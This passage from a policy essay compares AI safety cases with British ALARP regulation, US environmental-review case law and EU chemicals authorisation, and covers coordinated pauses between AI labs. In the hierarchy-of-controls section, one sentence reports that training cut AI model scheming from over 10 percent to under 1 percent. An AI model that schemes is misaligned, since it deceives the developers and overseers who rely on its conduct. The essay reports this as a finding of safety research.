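A also has to decide how far to trust a report that B has paused. If the report is true, pausing prevents 7 points of loss and causes 3, so A gains 4. If it is false, pausing prevents 1 point of loss and causes 3, so A loses 2. A should therefore pause if it is more than one-third confident that the report is true. Suppose instead that A would lose 9 points by pausing alone, because B would take its customers and best researchers. A would then lose 8 points overall if the report were false, and should pause only if it is more than two-thirds confident. How well A needs to inspect B depends heavily on how much A would lose if B deceived it. Karnofsky warns that developers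 know little about each other's safeguards, and even less about models that their rivals are still training or using internally.

The default matters when A can't tell what B is doing. "Pause unless B proceeds" and "proceed unless B pauses" lead to the same action if A can see B clearly, but if it can't, A pauses under the first rule and proceeds under the second. Williams and Freund find a similar change of default in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if its rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

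Anthropic has already made some promises of this general kind. Its policy commits it to delay where necessary if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its comparable rivals can show they have contained the catastrophic risks. Neither is a promise to pause because others have paused. Mowshowitz objects that the promises also don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic faces a strong rival with worse safeguards. Karnofsky answers that a promise to pause without good evidence about rivals could commit the company to something very damaging that nobody thinks is wise.

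B also has to believe A. Habryka argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a critic that the old policy was very clear about when the company would pause. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Hubinger replies that the policy was clear and that whether Anthropic might later change it was a separate question. Karnofsky adds that changing it took about a year of hard work. That difficulty offers some protection, but B would probably want a contract or a law before giving up 3 points' worth of business.

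### Listing every serious option and screening it openly

A developer could list every serious option, including those it can't adopt alone, then screen the list in public and fully assess only the options that pass. For each option it screens out, it would state whether the obstacle is technology, cost, law or competition, and who could remove it. This is a middle position between listing only what one developer can do and requiring it to assess everything.

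| Option | Obstacle | Who could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | None, so A assesses it fully | – |
| Pause if B verifiably pauses | None to making the promise | – |
| Year-long pause alone | Competition | B, governments |
| Security against the best state hackers | Technology | Security agencies, researchers |
| Joint pause | Competition, perhaps competition law | B, legislators, inspectors |

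A may still reject the three-month delay because it would lose too many sales, but it would have to argue, with figures, that the delay is undesirable, not that it is infeasible. A would also include a short entry on the joint pause, with a rough estimate of the 8 points it would avoid. Readers at B or in a government would then know what they could achieve by acting.

The nearest existing example is Anthropic's policy, which has one list of what the company will do and another of what the industry needs. Anthropic mostly gives a single reason, collective action, for the whole difference between them. The industry list consists of safeguards and arguments for safety, and doesn't include a joint pause. Mowshowitz complains that, by Anthropic's own account, anything less than the industry list must be too little to keep the world safe. He is right, but readers can see the shortfall only because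 Anthropic published both lists.

Once a developer has named who could remove an obstacle, a reader may also wonder whether it has asked them to. Williams and Freund think that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective action, it should by its own logic push harder for regulation, though they accept that the political climate makes this difficult. In some cases where it relies on marginal risk, Anthropic already requires itself to describe its efforts to influence policy. A screened list could include the same kind of description beside each option that depends on a government.

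The main drawback of listing these options is that it takes time from people who would often otherwise be improving the safeguards. Karnofsky warns that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they start to follow its wording and forget its purpose. "Serious" therefore has to be a demanding standard. One workable test is whether the option would plausibly avoid a large share of the remaining harm and whether some identifiable party could make it possible. The joint pause passes, since it would avoid four-fifths of the risk and B could make it happen. A plan that needs every government to ban large data centres within days fails, because no identifiable party could bring that about. Half a page should be enough to cover most of the options that fail this test.

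Greenblatt's doubts about safety cases are a reason to spend that half page. He sees less value in work that could only support a safety case, because a company that fails to make its case would probably go ahead anyway. He prefers work that could produce clear evidence of danger, which others might act on. An estimate of what a joint pause would avoid can help rivals and governments even if the developer that wrote it changes nothing.

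Padding is harder to prevent. A developer could list twenty hopeless options to look thorough, make its own proposal seem moderate, and hide the one delay it could easily have made. It could also claim that every option depends on governments and present itself as helpless. Reviewers can strike out the hopeless options. When the developer cites competition, they can ask which rival it means, how far behind that rival is, and how long a pause would have to last before the rival took the lead. The answers may show that the developer could pause for two weeks even if it couldn't pause for a year.

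The developer's incentives will be worst for options near the border. Karnofsky expects companies to report risks more honestly when no conclusion forces them to stop, while Mowshowitz fears that if the reports have no such consequences, they won't restrain anyone. This conflict hardly affects the joint pause, since A can describe it candidly without having to carry it out. It matters much more for the three-month delay, which A would have to assess and perhaps adopt if it admitted the delay was feasible.

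## How nuclear and other high-hazard industries choose which options to assess

British safety regulators have long dealt with operators who face the same temptation as developer A, because an operator that admits a safer option was practicable has to pay for it. The regulators therefore require operators to reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and to justify every measure they leave out.

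*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the British safety case to 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted it in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator chooses how to meet them, because the operator knows its plant best. The regulator then needs a way to judge whether the operator chose well.

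### From a mine road to a list of options

ALARP comes from a personal-injury claim, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of a road in its mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that this sacrifice counts for less as the risk grows.

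Two British regulators have written instructions for their inspectors based on this judgment. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers most workplaces, published its guidelines in 2001 and made minor updates in 2003. HSE (2025) is now reviewing them and calls the 2001 version historical. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued the current edition of its guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, in October 2025. The guide summarizes the test in two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that?

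For everyday hazards, the operator rarely needs a long list of options, because others have already compared them. It can follow "relevant good practice", the controls that normally bring the risk low enough in similar circumstances. These range from officially approved codes to an industry's unwritten habits. But where the risk is high or the plant is unusual, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects the operator to compare options itself.

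HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design*, last updated in 2003, recommends that operators consider designs in order of safety, starting with the safest that is practicable at all. The operator must adopt that design unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate. If it can show this, it applies the same test to the next safest design, and continues until it reaches one it can't rule out. ONR likewise tells inspectors to look for comparisons that begin with the safest option.

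Suppose a water company needs to disinfect its supply. It could use a process that needs no chlorine gas, keep a small tank of chlorine on site, or keep a large tank behind thick walls. A company that starts with the large tank may add a thicker wall and then an alarm without ever considering a process that doesn't need the gas. Most published methods for AI safety cases work the same way. If the company instead starts with the safest process, it must show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit before it can move on to the next option, and it can't show this without evidence of the cost.

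HSE's general principles use a different starting point for measuring costs and benefits. For an existing plant, HSE wants the operator to compare every option with the present situation. For a new plant, the baseline is an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. The operator can follow both sets of instructions by considering the safest option first and working out the costs and benefits of moving to it from the present situation.

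In its guide, ONR also expects the operator to consider partial options and combinations, and to ask whether it can install something simple quickly while it works on a fuller solution. In the invented biology example, the developer would then have considered the filter that was ready in two weeks separately from the months of testing bundled with it. If several options pass the test, HSE requires the operator to choose the one with the lowest remaining risk, even if another is much cheaper and nearly as safe.

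Finally, the operator writes down the options it rejected. HSE's design guidance says that there is no explicit general duty to record the options, but that it is difficult to see how an operator could prove its case without mentioning the ones it discarded. ONR goes further and expects operators to document every option they considered and justify how they chose.

### Which costs count

An operator can't use lack of money as an excuse for omitting a safety measure. ONR holds all operators to the same standard whatever their size or resources, and HSE also disregards the operator's finances and the viability of its project. This is stricter than the everyday idea of economic feasibility. If monitoring that adds 20 percent to computing costs is reasonably practicable for OpenAI, a smaller company running a comparable risk couldn't omit it merely because it would run out of money. ONR does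 make a small allowance, since difficulties in setting priorities or finding the means to act can sometimes count as time or trouble.

An operator that has to shut down a power station to fit a safety device may count the lost income as part of the device's cost, but only income it wouldn't have lost anyway. If it could fit the device during planned maintenance, it can't count the whole shutdown. Under the same rule, an AI developer could count the sales it would lose by delaying a release for three months, but not those lost during any weeks it needed anyway to finish the product. It could also count sales lost to a rival, but it would have to show that this loss was grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.

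ONR says the calculation should exclude risks and sacrifices outside the operator's own undertaking. In the biology example, the developer could therefore count its own lost income but not what its users lose by waiting. Many people dislike this rule. ONR currently believes it has no authority to weigh national needs such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promise to change the law so that ONR can consider climate, economic growth and national security. AI developers who say that delay would hold back medicine are similarly asking for wider benefits to be considered.

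Joint options are also mostly missing. When two nuclear sites are next to each other, each must consider the danger it poses to the other, but ONR lets them combine their arguments about shared sacrifices only if the same legal entity owns both. Otherwise each site makes its own case, much as developers A and B did in the joint pause example. The government also plans to change part of this, because operators don't currently have to consider how their safety measures affect each other's programmes. The Ministry of Defence would manage risk across the defence nuclear programme, and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority would do the same for civil decommissioning. AI companies have no common owner that could manage risk across all of them.

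Anthropic worries that pausing alone would help less careful rivals, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can take a similar concern into account. When ONR decides whether to grant permission, it can consider how the balance of risk would change at another operator's site. The operator seeking permission can't use this in its own argument that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). So the regulator judges what others will do, rather than leaving that to the company that profits from the answer.

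### How much is grossly disproportionate

No court has said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula. The figures people quote come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. He suggested that an operator might refuse a measure to protect workers if it cost more than three times its benefit. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high. HSE describes these as rules of thumb.

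HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn by HSE, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. Suppose a safety valve would halve the chance of an explosion that kills a hundred people, from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand over the life of the plant. On average, the valve would prevent a hundredth of a death, a benefit worth £16,500. If that benefit is multiplied by a factor of two, the operator must buy the valve if it costs up to £33,000. A factor of ten raises the limit to £165,000.

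Both regulators warn against relying on calculations like this. HSE says a cost-benefit analysis can't be the sole argument, and ONR says most operators don't need one. An operator that uses one should vary the assumptions to see whether the result changes.

Critics say the test is too strict. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judge in *Baker v Quantum*, who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on a law that requires employers to do only what is reasonably practicable. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation agreed in 2025 and proposed requiring proportionate measures. The government has chosen to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, and said in March 2026 that it intended to finish by the end of the year. However, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that by the end of September a think tank had found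 significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

The government complains that the industry has pushed ALARP well past the point of usefulness. Its example is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources. It says the target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no health benefit. The government has a motive to say this because it wants reactors quickly, but the comparison is a fair warning that a regulator can keep asking what more an operator could do long after further measures have stopped mattering.

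### Risks that are too high, and safeguards already in place

ALARP alone would allow an operator to run a very dangerous plant if every improvement were extremely expensive. British regulators prevent this with a separate upper limit on risk, and in practice high cost doesn't excuse an operator who exceeds it. ONR's guide says that a risk can be unacceptable even when the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. If an ageing plant's risk becomes intolerable, ONR expects the operator to stop running it unless there is no safer alternative. HSE's withdrawn guidance instead says that an operator with an intolerable risk can't show ALARP at all and must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost".

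The legal duty to reduce risk applies even when a risk is already very low, although ONR pays little attention to such risks. An operator that meets ONR's basic safety levels for a new plant must still look for further options, whereas an AI developer held only to an absolute risk limit would not have to once it met the limit.

Giving up the whole project is the option that ALARP least often leads to. HSE says it couldn't reject a design, and so prevent a business from going ahead, if the business could not achieve its "very essence or ethos" without that design. It expects such cases to be rare, because a business can usually achieve its essence in several ways. An AI developer that already sells access to vetted customers would find it difficult to maintain that public release is the essence of its business. In this system, an operator gives up a project mainly because the risk is above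 the upper limit. An AI developer that adopted ALARP without an upper limit would leave out the part most likely to make it give up a project.

Operators sometimes argue that removing an existing safeguard would save enough to justify the added risk, which safety engineers call "reverse ALARP". HSE allows operators to relax their controls when circumstances change, but only if the risk remains as low as is reasonably practicable afterwards. An operator therefore can't justify removing a safeguard just by showing that the savings outweigh the added harm.

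For example, suppose a safeguard costs 8 to install and 2 a year to run, and prevents 1 unit of harm a year. Over five years it costs 18 and prevents 5, a ratio of 3.6. If the factor is 3, the operator doesn't have to install it. But once the safeguard is installed, removing it would save only the running costs, which are 10 over five years. The ratio is then 2, so the operator has to keep a safeguard it didn't have to install.

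Not all practitioners agree. When neil88 and andybz (2019) discussed relaxing controls on a forum for safety professionals, neil88 included the case of a company that had become uncompetitive because its controls were out of line with industry standards. HSE is stricter. It says that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of good practice, so a developer couldn't drop a filter merely because its rivals had released their models without one.

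### Removing the hazard first

The guidance also ranks the options by type, in an order known as the hierarchy of controls. ONR prefers removing a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to guarding against it. Among guards, it prefers engineered protection to rules that people have to follow, and measures that protect everyone to measures that protect one person at a time. An AI developer could apply the hierarchy as follows.

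| Level | In a plant | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Use a hydraulic fluid that can't burn | Don't give the model the dangerous ability |
| Reduce it | Store less of the chemical | Train a weaker model, or switch off its access to tools |
| Engineered protection | Automatic shut-off | Classifiers, security of the weights |
| Rules and procedures | Training and inspections | Usage policies, staff who review alerts |
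| Individual protection | Gloves and masks | Warnings to the people an attacker might target |

Most safety measures that developers apply to a finished model fall in the lower three rows. Refusal training is probably closer to a guard too, since the model still has the dangerous ability.

The ranking makes sense because safeguards can fail. If the fluid can't burn, nobody has to notice the fire alarm. Likewise, if a model has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, an attacker gains less by getting past its filters. Feakins and colleagues similarly attribute the safety of aircraft engines to careful engineering decisions throughout development, rather than to the engines passing their final tests. They think much of the work on AI safety cases relies too heavily on final tests.

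Developers can reduce some hazards that they can't remove. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent by training models to reason about safety rules. Before the developer accepted the remaining scheming, an inspector from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) would ask what more it could do, and whether training the model differently would have avoided the problem.

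The hierarchy is an order of preference, so a developer may still reject the top row if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. The developer must also check whether an option creates new hazards. In HSE's example, a builder puts up screens to protect passers-by from falling objects, but the workers who install the screens might fall. If the risk to the workers is greater than the risk to passers-by, even when both are properly controlled, the builder should leave the screens out. A developer that removed all knowledge of pathogens from a model used by hospitals would need to compare risks in the same way.

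HSE expects less of existing plants than of new ones, because a measure that is reasonably practicable in a new plant can cost too much to add to an old one. An AI developer could exploit a similar allowance by training a model before assessing the alternatives. HSE addresses this problem at plants by involving its inspectors while the operator is still choosing between concepts.

ONR sometimes accepts that a safeguard isn't worth adding to an old plant that will soon close, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed. It also wants operators to assess the whole period of a risk instead of one part at a time. An AI developer might make the same argument about a model it will replace in six months, but the risk will continue if the next model has the same dangerous ability.

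### The Nimrod

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave published his official review in 2009.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had written the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had largely assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had been flying for more than thirty years. They treated the safety case as a way to document that assumption. BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified, and it misjudged the danger that destroyed the aircraft, in which leaking fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have revealed this danger.

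ALARP couldn't help here, because operators only look for ways to reduce dangers they have noticed. While the safety case treated the fire risk as under control, nobody was going to compare the cost of switching off the hot-air system with the cost of insulating it better. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could make the same mistake, because its staff may list alternatives to justify a decision that everyone regards as made.

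Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but cite the Nimrod as a warning that they can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. The government made a similar complaint about nuclear safety cases in 2026, calling them excessively detailed and saying that consultancies write them "to tick boxes for regulators". More paperwork about rejected options could make this problem worse.

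### Applying the rule to AI

AI has little settled good practice. Feakins and colleagues consider this one of the biggest obstacles, since AI developers mostly can't derive their safety requirements from established standards as carmakers and others can. They suggest building standards around the capability levels that AI companies already use, although engineers have long doubted similar levels in other industries.

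But under British guidance, industries without good practice should compare their options more thoroughly, and ONR specifically asks for more rigour in such cases. The novelty of AI is therefore a reason to consider more alternatives, at least until standards exist.

Good practice can also rise over time. HSE expects a new facility to be no riskier than the best existing practice for comparable functions, and encourages inspectors to ask whether one company's best practice has become the standard for everyone. ONR is more cautious and says the law doesn't require best practice. Under HSE's approach, a careful developer raises the requirements for its rivals, whereas a careless one lowers them under the marginal-risk standard that AI companies often use.

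Developers also lack data on failure rates. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody has decades of records for a new language model. Many AI risks also involve attackers, who look for weak points and change their methods when a defence works. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have usually kept safety cases and security cases apart, and they expect many of the quantitative methods to struggle with AI.

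ALARP is mainly a matter of reasoned argument. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says that where an accident could be very severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. A developer can therefore argue that vetting users is safer than open access without knowing either risk exactly. This is harder when it is unclear which option is safer, for example when choosing between releasing now with heavy monitoring and releasing in three months with a better filter and less monitoring.

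Estimating the value of avoiding a catastrophe is a more serious problem. Suppose a delay would lower the chance of an event that kills a million people from two in a hundred thousand to one in a hundred thousand, preventing ten deaths on average. At HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, multiplied by a factor of ten, the developer must accept the delay if it costs up to £165 million. With a tenfold error either way, as in the biology example, the limit could be from £16.5 million to £1.65 billion.

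A million deaths in one event may well be more than a million times as bad as one death. HSE says in its principles that society dislikes one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. In later guidance on chemical plants, HSE reported that research had questioned putting this dislike into a formula, and it went back to counting expected deaths. If regulators haven't settled how to weigh large accidents at chemical plants, AI developers are unlikely to settle how to weigh human extinction. An upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe would avoid part of the problem, but somebody would still have to choose the limit and estimate the chance.

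Habli and colleagues would widen the comparison with their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. "Balanced" means that affected people or their representatives discuss the trade-offs, so that a developer doesn't gain safety by unjustifiably reducing fairness or human autonomy. "Integrated" means that the safety case covers the whole system in which people use the model. They point out that a general-purpose model does no harm by itself, because someone has to want the harm and have the resources to cause it.

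Their approach includes options that a study of the model alone would miss, such as human oversight in a hospital or a second system that checks the first. It is also hard to reconcile with ALARP, which weighs risk against the operator's own sacrifice and leaves out most of what other people gain or lose. A developer could learn which losses matter to the people affected by talking with them, but would still need a rule for how much loss is too much.

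The developer of a general-purpose model also controls only some of these options, since it can't supervise the staff of every hospital that uses its model. But ALARP covers risks within the operator's control or influence, and a developer can influence hospitals by refusing to supply those that have no human oversight, or by making oversight a condition of the contract.

An AI developer that adopts ALARP voluntarily decides for itself whether it has complied. British operators also write their own safety cases, but HSE can reject one because it knows of a better design. ONR acknowledges that its own view isn't final, and a court can decide if an operator and its regulator disagree about whether a rejected option was reasonably practicable.

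## How courts have ruled on which alternatives must be considered

British safety law deals with alternatives indirectly, through ALARP. American law on environmental impact statements and European law on hazardous chemicals explicitly require the study of alternatives. American judges have been ruling on how far that requirement extends since the early 1970s, and European judges since the 2010s.

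### The American duty

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires a federal agency to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must cover "alternatives to the proposed action", including what would happen if the agency did nothing. The agency publishes a draft, and the public then has 45 days to comment (Saren, 2025, *Using AI in NEPA Review*).

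NEPA lets an agency choose a worse option after studying a better one, so it is less strict than ALARP, which can require an operator to adopt the safer option. Because listing an option takes an agency little effort, most lawsuits about alternatives concern options the agency left out or barely discussed.

### Options outside the agency's own powers

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Morton* (1972). In June 1971, President Nixon called for more offshore oil, and the Interior Department proposed to lease almost 380,000 acres of seabed, mostly off Louisiana, beside the largest coastal marsh of its kind in the United States. The department's environmental impact statement described the danger of oil spills so frankly that a witness for the Audubon Society, a conservation group, thought it made a strong case against leasing.

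The department was much briefer about alternatives. It considered leaving out the riskiest tracts and dropped eight near a wildlife refuge. It also considered waiting for safer drilling technology but saw no advantage, because it could require oil companies to add new technology later. It then named eight other ways to get energy and said their environmental effects were beyond the scope of the statement. One of these alternatives was ending the quotas on imported oil, which the department had no power to do.

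Three conservation groups sued. The government argued that an agency only has to discuss options it can adopt itself. Two of the three judges disagreed, because the statement also goes to Congress and the President, who could have ended the quotas. They added that the lease sale was part of a national energy plan. If every department discussed only what it could do alone, nobody would compare the plan with its alternatives.

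The majority set limits too.

| Alternative to the lease sale | Did the department have to discuss its effects? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ending oil import quotas | Yes | Congress or the President could do it |
| A source that would replace only part of the oil | Yes, if reasonably available | It might allow a smaller sale |
| Oil shale, tar sands, liquefied coal, geothermal energy | No | They would supply little before 1980, and the department expected a shortage in the mid-1970s |
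| Anything that depends on repealing the antitrust laws | No | Too remote from reality |

The judges were less clear about nuclear power, gas prices and state limits on oil production, saying only that an option isn't excluded merely because it needs new legislation. The discussion of alternatives could be short and could refer to other agencies' studies, and it didn't require a "crystal ball".

Judge MacKinnon, who dissented in part, would have limited the alternatives to realistic options available in the time the official had to act. He feared that statements would otherwise grow to "limitless proportions". He disagreed with the majority mainly because he thought this statement was for officials inside the agency's own review process, so it didn't need to inform Congress about laws that Congress might change.

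The same disagreement applies to whether developer A's safety case should cover a joint pause with developer B. If only A's board reads it, MacKinnon's shorter list is probably enough. If A publishes it or sends it to a government, the majority's reasoning applies, because some readers could help bring one about.

The department's argument against waiting also has a counterpart in AI. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has less reason to delay release than one that publishes the weights, because only the first can add a better filter afterward.

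### Options that hardly anyone had considered

Six years later, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court limited an agency's duty to identify alternatives on its own. Part of the case concerned a utility's plan to build two nuclear reactors in Midland, Michigan. Local opponents said the Atomic Energy Commission should have considered energy conservation, since the utility might not need the reactors if people used less electricity. A lower court agreed.

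The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the list of alternatives must be "bounded by some notion of feasibility", and that a statement doesn't fail just because the agency missed an option that was uncommon or unknown at the time. The Commission had approved the reactors in 1972, before the oil embargo made conservation a mainstream policy.

The Court also blamed the opponents, who had raised conservation among a long list of objections but hadn't backed it up with evidence. According to *Vermont Yankee*, a comment on the ruling in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, the Court mostly restated existing standards on alternatives that outsiders propose.

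This seems fair to an agency that has to decide based on what is known at the time, but it is harder on outsiders, who may have good ideas without the money or data to develop them. An outside critic of an AI model is usually in a worse position than the opponents in Michigan, because the developer holds most of the evidence about what a stronger filter would achieve.

### Purposes that leave only one option

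An agency can also shorten the list of alternatives by defining its purpose narrowly, as the developer in the biology example did by including a release date in its aim. Two appeals courts reached different results on this in the 1990s.

In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), residents challenged a plan to enlarge the airport in Toledo, Ohio, for a freight airline that wanted to move its hub there from Fort Wayne, Indiana. The Federal Aviation Administration had studied in detail only the options of approving the plan and doing nothing. Clarence Thomas, then an appeals judge, wrote that an agency may not define its goal so narrowly that only one option could meet it, or so broadly that countless options could. But he thought it was reasonable for the agency to aim at a cargo hub in Toledo, and an airport in another city couldn't serve that goal. Judge Buckley dissented on this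 point because he thought the agency had relied too heavily on the airline's view of which sites would work.

In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply water to itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers assumed that both had to get their water from a single source, so it never studied supplying them separately. The court rejected the Corps's environmental impact statement. It warned that an agency could evade NEPA by contriving "a purpose so slender" that it rules out competing options.

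The two rulings are compatible, but only barely. An airport in Fort Wayne would not have brought jobs to Toledo, while people in Marion could drink water from any source. On this reading, a project's stated purpose may specify who should benefit but shouldn't specify how.

### Feasible, or merely what the applicant wants

In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, issued guidance known as the Forty Questions. It told agencies to include options that were practical or feasible in technical and economic terms, rather than "simply desirable from the standpoint of the applicant". An option could qualify even if the applicant disliked it or couldn't carry it out.

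Under this test, an AI developer couldn't leave a release to vetted users off its list merely because it would earn half as much.

The government has since changed the wording several times. In 2020, under President Trump, the Council required reasonable alternatives to also meet the applicant's goals, if there was an applicant. It removed this condition in 2022, under President Biden. In 2023, Congress added its own test to NEPA, which requires a reasonable range of alternatives that are "technically and economically feasible" and meet the proposal's purpose and need. Saren describes these amendments as mostly turning long-standing regulatory principles into statute.

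The 2023 wording doesn't mention the applicant's goals, but an agency can reintroduce them when it defines the purpose. The wording also doesn't specify for whom an option must be economically feasible. A measure that OpenAI could afford but a start-up couldn't might or might not count as feasible, depending on how an agency interprets the term.

In 2025, the Council withdrew the binding regulations it had first issued in 1978 and left each agency to follow its own procedures. The 1981 guidance interpreted those regulations, so it lost most of its force when they were withdrawn.

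The Supreme Court then told judges to interfere less. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court had ruled that the environmental impact statement didn't adequately cover the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

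The Court applied this deference to choices about feasible alternatives as well as effects. It didn't overrule *Morton* or *Simmons*, but a challenger would probably find it harder to win either case today.

### The lead chromate case

Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, a company that wants to sell or use certain very hazardous substances needs an authorisation from the European Commission. If the company can't show that it adequately controls the risk, it must show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The company writes the analysis of alternatives, and the European Chemicals Agency then invites anyone else to submit information about other alternatives.

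The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) concerned two lead pigments, one yellow and one red, used in road markings, warning signs and paint for steel bridges. The pigments can cause cancer and harm human reproduction. In 2013, DCC Maastricht applied for permission to sell them for six uses. During the consultation, one participant argued that, under certain conditions, alternatives were available for all six. Officials later heard that one member state had banned the pigments in road markings 20 years earlier.

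The Commission granted the authorisation anyway in 2016. It allowed customers to use the pigments only where they needed performance that nothing else could match, and it required them to report on possible alternatives by June 2017. Sweden sued. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019 (*Sweden v Commission*, T-837/16), and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment two years later.

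REACH forbids authorisation where a suitable alternative exists, and the judges objected mainly that the Commission granted it before settling whether one did. The Commission asked customers to investigate afterwards, which showed that it still didn't know. Restricting the authorisation to cases of real need didn't help, because the regulation already required that. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it released a model to everyone and promised to find out later whether vetted access would have been enough.

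The Commission complained that the General Court had demanded an impossible level of proof. The Court of Justice replied that the applicant doesn't need absolute certainty, and that the Commission may approve an application if it has examined enough reliable information and only negligible doubts remain. If more serious doubts remain, it must refuse. The applicant bears the burden of proof under REACH, whereas the opponents bore it in *Vermont Yankee*. Safety cases also put the burden on the developer, so the European rule fits them better.

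The Commission also admitted that alternatives to the pigments were on the market. It had rejected them because they didn't perform as well, and it had required that there be no loss of performance. The Court of Justice doubted that the decision rested on this requirement, but said the decision would have been unlawful if it had. Requiring a substitute to match the original in every respect would prevent most substitution, even though substitution is the purpose of the regulation.

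This applies to a developer that dismisses a stronger filter because the filtered model sometimes refuses harmless questions about biology. The developer can count these refusals as a drawback of the filter, but they don't rule out the filtered model as an alternative.

### Suitable for the applicant, or available in general

The General Court also had to decide whose circumstances determine whether an alternative is "suitable". The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) explains how the Commission applies the court's answer in two steps. The applicant first checks whether an alternative is available in general across the European market, which means that it is safer, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and ready in sufficient quantities outside the laboratory. The applicant then checks whether it and its customers could use that alternative.

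| Is an alternative available in general? | Is it feasible for the applicant? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | The Commission may authorise the use |
| Yes | No | It may authorise the use if the applicant submits a substitution plan |
| Yes | Yes | It must refuse |

In the first two cases, the benefits must also outweigh the risk. A substitution plan is a commitment to switch to the alternative on a stated timetable, with reasons for each step.

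The middle row is a useful compromise for AI. Suppose the leading developers all run a classifier that catches most requests for help with weapons, and a small company can't afford it. The small company could acknowledge that the classifier is a real alternative, explain why it can't use it yet, and commit to a date for adopting it. ALARP would be stricter, since being unable to afford the classifier wouldn't excuse the company from using it. If the company compared only the options it could afford, it would never have to mention the classifier.

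Counting what other companies can do also changes competition, because a company can profit from making a safer product if that product can block another company's application. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) quotes an official, Anne-Marie Vass, as saying that the General Court's decision was good for companies already developing less dangerous products.

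One weakness of REACH is that it doesn't count alternatives still in development, even at an advanced stage. The stronger filter in the biology example needed three more months, so it wouldn't count if the decision were due next week. The *Morton* court likewise let the Interior Department set aside energy sources that weren't ready. Both regimes partly correct for this by revisiting the question. European authorisations have review dates, and the American judges expected the new technologies to be considered again at later lease sales. A developer can't revisit its decision in this way once it has published a model's weights.

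Applicants can also still present their preferences as technical requirements. *Lead Chromate case and SEAC* (2021), by the environmental law charity ClientEarth, accuses the EU committee that assesses alternatives of continuing to allow this after the rulings. ClientEarth found that the committee often compared substitutes with the hazardous substance itself, when it should have asked what job the substance had to do. In one case, the committee accepted that customers would buy only a product that performed equally well in every respect.

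Another applicant wanted to keep using a chromium compound to plate car parts, and the committee based its conclusion largely on how customers wanted the parts to look. One member dissented because the applicant hadn't convincingly shown that the finish of a few plated parts affected demand for the whole car. The main proposal from ClientEarth, a campaign group, would still let applicants rely on customers' wishes if they document them and show that the customers knew about the hazard and the alternatives.

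### Delay and paperwork

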